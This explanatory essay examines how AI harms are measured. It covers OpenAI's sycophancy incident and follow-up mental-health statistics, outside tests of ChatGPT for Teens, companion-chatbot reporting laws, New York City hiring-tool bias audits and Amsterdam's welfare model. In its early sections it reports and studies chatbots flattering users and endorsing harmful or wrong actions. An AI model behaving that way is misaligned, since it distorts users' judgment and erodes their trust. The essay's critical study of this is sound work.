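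Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Yet no test in the release process measured it. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good quantitative results. It chose to release the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

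OpenAI then said that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

It also said it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This change might filter out flattery that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome, but it would do less for someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot and remains happy with it.

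### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

OpenAI's account leaves open how strongly people favor sycophantic answers, and whether such answers do any harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both questions. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, three sets of prompts and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

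- 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.
- 3,027 prompts were general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher.

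The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase over zero is undefined. The rates for the harmful statements and the advice requests exclude responses that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only about 22% of responses to the harmful statements counted, so explicit endorsements were closer to a tenth of all responses to those statements than to half. The researchers report that their findings held when they also counted implicit approval.

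The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models and another to disapprove.

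After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

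Quality ratings and return visits are close to what an A/B test records, so a developer who A/B tested the two chatbots would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologize. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up clicks to conversations that could distort their judgment, which suggests that the same thing happens outside the laboratory.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the wording was identical. People rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. A low satisfaction score therefore does not show that advice had little influence.

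The study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologized or established who had been at fault in the real conflicts. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, the team explained that it had sought ambiguous, low-stakes disputes, so some participants who became more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, since the forum had already judged them, but the researchers had selected them because GPT-4o disagreed with the forum's verdict.

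### Prevalence in real conversations

Sycophancy is common enough to study with a few thousand people. Some of the harms that worry regulators most, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, are far rarer, and only the operator can search millions of conversations for them. OpenAI's October 2025 post, which gave its estimate for psychosis and mania, also included figures for suicide and self-harm and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, based on several kinds of measure.

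| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Compliance on hard test conversations, August 2025 model | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Compliance on hard test conversations, October 2025 model | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
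| Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real use since August | 65% | 65% | 80% |

The first two rows measure prevalence among users, not how well ChatGPT responded. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people a week whose conversations include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

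The two suicide figures in the table use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The 1.2 million therefore excludes people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. The rows also can't be added to get the total number of people at risk, because OpenAI counted some users in more than one category.

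The 1.2 million figure also isn't a count of people ChatGPT has harmed, since many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and includes thoughts people never shared, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly rate to show whether ChatGPT helps or harms users, which would require a comparison group.

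OpenAI also did not publish its detector's error rates, which an outsider would need to correct the estimates for false alarms and missed cases.

### What the 91% measures

The compliance scores come from a different set of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw a bad response. An automated grader judged the model's responses against the company's rules. The October model complied 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August.

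ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) wrongly reported that OpenAI "admits" ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. A response could fail OpenAI's test for reasons other than a missing helpline, and OpenAI had warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 5% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as the ones in the test, and the model fails in 9% of those and 0.5% of the easier ones. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million users would give 108,000 failures a week, almost ten times too many. The gap could be smaller under different assumptions, and real users may also run into failures that the test writers did not think of.

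A regulator would most want to know the share of real conversations in which ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI seems to have an estimate, because it says that non-compliant responses about suicide and self-harm in real use fell by 65%, but it gives only the change. Falls from 10% to 3.5% and from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, yet the first leaves ten times as many bad responses.

Hard tests are still useful. When failures are rare in ordinary use, a random sample of conversations must be very large to contain enough of them to show whether a new model is better. A test of difficult cases can show a difference with only a thousand conversations. The rise from 77% to 91% is good evidence that the model improved on conversations of that kind.

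### Who decides what counts as a good response

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with this work. Some wrote ideal responses, some rated the models' responses, and some did both or gave general advice. When several of them judged whether the same response was desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

This is less agreement than it sounds, because two people who guessed at random would also agree fairly often. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

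kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians call half of all responses desirable, chance agreement is 50%, and OpenAI's figures correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they call 80% desirable, chance agreement is 68%, and kappa drops to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but did not publish the share of responses that clinicians found desirable, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer.

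The disagreement also affects how to interpret the compliance scores, because no grader can match every expert if experts often differ on whether a response is good. A score of 91% means the model follows OpenAI's rules in 91% of the test conversations, though some clinicians would have written different rules.

OpenAI also uses its guides to desired behavior both to train the model and to track its performance. This resembles the problem with the thumbs-up clicks, although expert-reviewed rules are a much better target than user approval. A model can get better at following a particular set of rules without improving as much by an independent clinician's standards. Clinicians reported smaller gains than the automated test showed. On emotional reliance, failures on the automated test fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction, while clinicians saw a 42% reduction in undesired responses. But the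 clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated results were relative to an earlier version of GPT-5, so the gap may have other causes.

OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, defined the signs of distress, built the detector, selected the hard conversations and decided which results to publish. It acknowledges that its estimates may change as it refines its definitions and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. If OpenAI next reported that 0.10% of users had signs of suicidal planning, readers would not know whether fewer people were in danger or the definition had narrowed. OpenAI could settle this by applying the old and new definitions to the same month of conversations and publishing both results.

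### OpenAI's reports in 2026

When the October figures came out, Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year that would show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's next two reports on the subject did not include such data.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. It describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gives no results from them. It also notes that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. OpenAI did not say whether the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning was still 0.15%. If it was, the larger audience would have raised the weekly number to about 1.35 million.

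OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A question that looks innocent by itself may be alarming if the same person talked about suicide the day before. On difficult tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI says safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It also says its updates improved safe responses within single long conversations by 50% and 16%, respectively.

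OpenAI again published the changes without the underlying rates. If the score rose by 50%, it must have started at or below about 67%, because it cannot exceed 100%. So before the update, the model gave the intended safe response in at most two-thirds of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting score was at most 50%.

OpenAI made better use of user preference this time. It checked whether the safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. Users can judge whether an everyday chat has become more annoying, and OpenAI did not treat their preferences as evidence that the feature was safe.

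### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's prevalence estimates because they cannot see other people's conversations, but they can open accounts and test how ChatGPT responds. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for children, has done this repeatedly. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), published less than three weeks after OpenAI's October figures, it found that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots now responded better to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. It still judged them unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support and reported failures in handling conditions including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

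It had a better opportunity in August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger protections, including more alerts to parents. Common Sense Media had tested teen accounts in the weeks before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterward. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

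| Share of the 201 prompts where the response... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media concludes that support for teenagers in crisis is inadequate, and it rates the product an unacceptable risk. But the results are mixed. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use. Clinical reviewers found much of the advice sound. The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could be due to chance. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences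 in results.

The alerts to parents drew more attention. Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but it added this condition to its help pages only after seeing the draft. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so the lack of alerts from them is weak evidence about whether the detector works. Others had been linked for longer and still triggered no alerts. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

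Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports results from an older test account. The ratio in the headline is a poor measure of how often the system fails, because only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource and a parent would not need a separate alert for each one. A more useful test would count how many separate crises led to an alert and measure how long each alert took to arrive.

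Testers also came across ChatGPT's own satisfaction measures. While a tester posing as a teenager described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT showed two responses and a prompt to choose the preferred one. In another conversation, about disordered eating, it showed a request for an App Store rating. If OpenAI keeps such answers, some of its preference data comes from people in crisis.

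Common Sense Media is independent of OpenAI, but it campaigns for regulation of chatbots and did not measure how often its raters agreed. Its published method at least lets readers see these weaknesses. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI for information about real users. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists facts that OpenAI had not disclosed, including how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI has since released its first report on teen use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

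### What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI published its October figures voluntarily, but regulators had already begun to ask for such information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how OpenAI and other chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*.

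California has gone further by requiring some reporting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law names no products, but ChatGPT probably qualifies, since people use it for much more than work.

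From July 1, 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with three items:

1. the number of times in the previous calendar year that the chatbot referred a user to a crisis service
2. the operator's procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts among users
3. its procedures for preventing the chatbot from responding with content about suicidal thoughts or actions

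The office will publish data from these reports. The only number in the reports, the count of referrals, will be hard to interpret. It could rise because the chatbot has more users, more of them are in distress, the detector has improved or the detector raises more false alarms. It also leaves out people the chatbot should have referred but didn't. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The first makes a referral in 90% of them and the second in 50%. Their reports will show 90,000 and 50,000 referrals, and a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the second chatbot has fewer users at risk.

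Dividing referrals by the number of users would help a little, but the law limits the report to the listed items, and the number of users is not among them. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts among users, but the law does not require them to report what they find. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law also gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore comply fully and produce figures that nobody can compare.

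Other states have followed California. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts about a dozen states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Both require operators to post annual reports on their own websites describing their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains.

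An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Common Sense Media supported the audits as part of the bill, and an industry coalition opposed them. The enacted law has no such requirement, so the Office of Suicide Prevention will have to publish each company's referral count without an independent check.

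## Hiring tools in New York City: the impact ratio

New York City's law on hiring software requires independent audits, which California's legislators removed from their chatbot law before passing it. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an outside auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

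Every audit must report impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. It equals 1 when a tool selects both groups at the same rate, and it falls as the gap widens.

### Which tools need an audit

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to give candidates a score, category or recommendation. A program that ranks résumés to decide who gets an interview can need an audit even if a person makes the final choice. The law applies only to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs tied to a city office. Software that searches for people who have not yet applied is exempt.

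The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and sets its detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if it gives a résumé score 60% of the weight, but not if it weighs the score and an interview equally.

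Employers whose tools are covered have three duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must test the tool every year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, sell or use it, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.
- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and the impact ratios. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.
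- **Notice.** At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about it and name the characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but this law does not oblige the employer to offer one.

An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law imposes no duties on the vendor that built the tool.

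### How auditors calculate the ratio

Some tools sort applicants into those who advance and those who don't. Others give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how high is high enough. The rule has a formula for each:

selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all applicants in the group

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group

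impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The combinations matter because a tool can treat men and women equally overall, and Black and white applicants equally overall, while disadvantaging particular combinations, as in this invented example:

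| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |

The selection rate is 40% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. An audit that checked sex and race only separately would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group.

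The scoring rate can be a poor guide to who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, for a ratio of 0.33, which the audit doesn't have to report.

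### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

The ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

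Under federal law, a low ratio only starts an inquiry into disparate impact, which occurs when a practice produces unequal results for different groups, even if no one intended to discriminate. A worker who sues must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, such as finding people who can do the job. The worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would discriminate less.

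New York City adopted the calculation without the rest of this procedure and set no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit's results. It adds that employers must still obey federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws, which may require them to act on a bad result.

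### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not reflect the number of people it is based on. If 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75. It is also 0.75 if 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women advance. Chance is a plausible explanation for the gap in the smaller sample. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap of at least ten percentage points in either direction would still occur about 14% of the time with 100 people in each group, but only about three times in a million with 1,000 in each.

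DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, and its made-up examples show why one would help. In the first, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. That is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, and advancing one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90.

The auditor could also leave that ratio out, because the rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This exemption seems meant to exclude unreliable figures, but a group's share of the sample is a poor guide to reliability. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 in a sample of 100,000 applicants, although a group that large is ample for a precise estimate, but must report it for groups of four in the rule's second example, which has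 168 applicants.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good candidates. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. It would still score very well in a bias audit, because it would select about the same share of every large group and its ratios would be close to 1.

Conversely, a low ratio does not prove that a tool is unfair, since groups of applicants may differ in qualifications the job really requires. One of the *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* made this objection before DCWP finalized the rule, arguing that an audit based only on impact ratios treats any difference in scores between groups as bias. Other fairness measures compare how often a tool makes mistakes about each group, but they require a record of who was qualified, which employers rarely have for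 the applicants they rejected.

### What the published audits contain

The fullest study of the results is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central list. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The reports came from 31 organizations and 11 auditing firms. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

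#### Where the data came from

Under the rule, auditors should use historical data (records of real applicants), and 75% of the reports used it. An employer may pool its records with those of other companies that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs and set different cutoff scores. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. A company that supplied 1% of the applicants could reject nearly all the women among them without visibly changing the published ratio.

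If there is too little historical data, auditors may use "test data", which the rule defines only as data that is not historical. About 16% of the reports used it, and for the other 9% the researchers could not identify the type of data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios contain no information about the hiring tool.

#### How much was missing

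In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. DCWP forbids auditors to guess the missing details, so they cannot use a method like OpenAI's, which guesses such details from ChatGPT users' first names.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing data could matter. They supposed that all *x* applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to a single group, and then that the tool had either rejected or selected all of them:

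lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + *x*)

highest possible rate = (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

The method can be applied to DCWP's first example, in which the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

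Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case assumes the unknown applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages show that many ratios reported as above 0.8 could be below it once unknown applicants are included, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

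#### What the ratios were

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Of the individual breakdowns of tools' results, 23% contained a low ratio. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a nonwhite group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest had no clear pattern.

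These results are compatible with those in *Null Compliance*, although they seem worse. Nearly all the ratios in that paper were above 0.8 (96% of 386, according to Gerchick and colleagues). If 4% of ratios are low and an audit contains 23, it will have about one low ratio on average. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups, so the share of audits with any ratio below 0.8 is a poor measure of how common bias is.

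#### How auditors' choices changed the results

The rule defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors interpreted the rule differently and sometimes divided by another group's rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio, so two auditors with identical data could report ratios for the same group that fall above 0.8 in one audit and below it in the other.

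Auditors also often used the 2% exemption, most frequently for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for Native Americans. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. They also could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, though the law does not require employers to disclose it.

Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

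### How few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent their notices by email. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders cannot see how they make hiring decisions. The public can therefore count only the employers that comply, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

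It also makes the published ratios hard to generalize from. An employer that gets a bad result can reduce the tool's weight in its decisions until the tool no longer needs an audit, or keep the result private and risk a fine. At $1,500 a day, one violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Published audits therefore probably look more favorable than audits of a random sample of hiring tools would.

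### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

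In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They note that DCWP took its 32 companies from research by Cornell University and the ACLU. All 32 companies had therefore already published something, so the review could not have caught an employer that ignored the law completely.

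DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. One reason is that rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them, let alone how much weight it had. Another is that complaints often didn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

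DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But receiving few complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most complaints don't reach the agency.

### What changed in 2026

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had rarely used. Citing limited resources, it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

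The 2023 rules still apply, and DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists no later ones. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said that stricter enforcement could come quickly if DCWP acted on the recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees.

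Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, which goes further than New York City's requirement to publish impact ratios. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their tools but not to audit them. Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues.

### The case for a simple public number

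Despite its weaknesses, the impact ratio has practical advantages over most measures of bias. An auditor only needs to know how many people in each group applied and how many advanced. Vendors don't have to reveal how their software works, and nobody has to establish who would have been a good employee. When auditors use historical data, the ratio describes what happened to real applicants, whereas a test like BBQ measures a model's answers to invented questions.

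Readers can also check the arithmetic, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the stated selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Because the law makes employers publish the counts as well as the ratios, the researchers could spot these mistakes and combine 116 audits from 11 firms into one public dataset.

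The law's supporters also hoped that publishing the audits would let job seekers avoid employers with poor ratios, and that employers would then demand fairer tools. This depends on applicants finding the audits, understanding them and being able to pass up those jobs. *Null Compliance* concludes that ordinary job seekers gained little, partly because the reports were hard to find and use.

Most of these problems could be fixed without making the ratio more complicated. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them in one place, in a standard format. Employers would also have to keep old audits online. Some had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two. The ratio itself would be more informative if audits included a confidence interval, to show the role of chance,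 and selection rates at the employer's actual cutoff score.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The city's audits carry no penalty for a bad result, so much of their force depends on other laws that forbid unequal outcomes. The federal government has been retreating from enforcing such laws since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since stopped bringing disparate-impact cases.

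In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. According to the Courthouse News Service report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office argued that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to consider race when they hire. In its view, the law prohibits only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and hiring tests are presumptively related to the job. On that reading, an impact ratio of 0.5 would not be enough by itself to support a discrimination claim.

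The worry about pressure on employers has some basis as a point about measurement, because an employer could keep its impact ratio above 0.8 by adjusting its choices to balance the numbers, without making its tool any better at judging applicants. But without statistics on outcomes, it is very hard to discover that a tool unintentionally disadvantages a group, since the developers of a résumé-screening program may not know which patterns it has learned.

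The EEOC also plans to repeal its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The agency's agenda projected a final decision for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared at the time of writing, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Disparate impact remains part of the Civil Rights Act, as former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) emphasizes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the act sets the right test for any screening tool, old or new, which is whether the tool measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 does not include that test, and an impact ratio cannot show whether a tool passes it.

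One federal change could affect the city's audits directly. Local Law 144 does not list racial and ethnic groups itself. New York City (2021) defined them as the categories that employers must use in the EEO-1, a report to the EEOC on the race and sex of their workers. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the report, and in December its commissioners voted 2–1 to end the data collection, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*. If employers no longer have to report any categories, it will be unclear which groups the city's auditors must compare. The City Council could solve this by writing the categories into its own law. But if employers stop asking people for their race and sex because they have no federal report to file, the lost data would be harder to make up for.

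## Welfare screening in Amsterdam: conflicting definitions of fairness

New York's impact ratio does not measure how often a hiring tool is wrong about applicants. Welfare offices have better records for judging accuracy, because their investigators find out whether suspicious applications contained errors. Amsterdam used such records to build and test Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city made an unusual effort to make the model fair, but abandoned it after a live pilot revealed new biases.

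Most public knowledge of Smart Check comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for officials to run on the real data and received only aggregate results. This let the reporters examine the system without seeing anyone's file, but they had to trust the city's figures.

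### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

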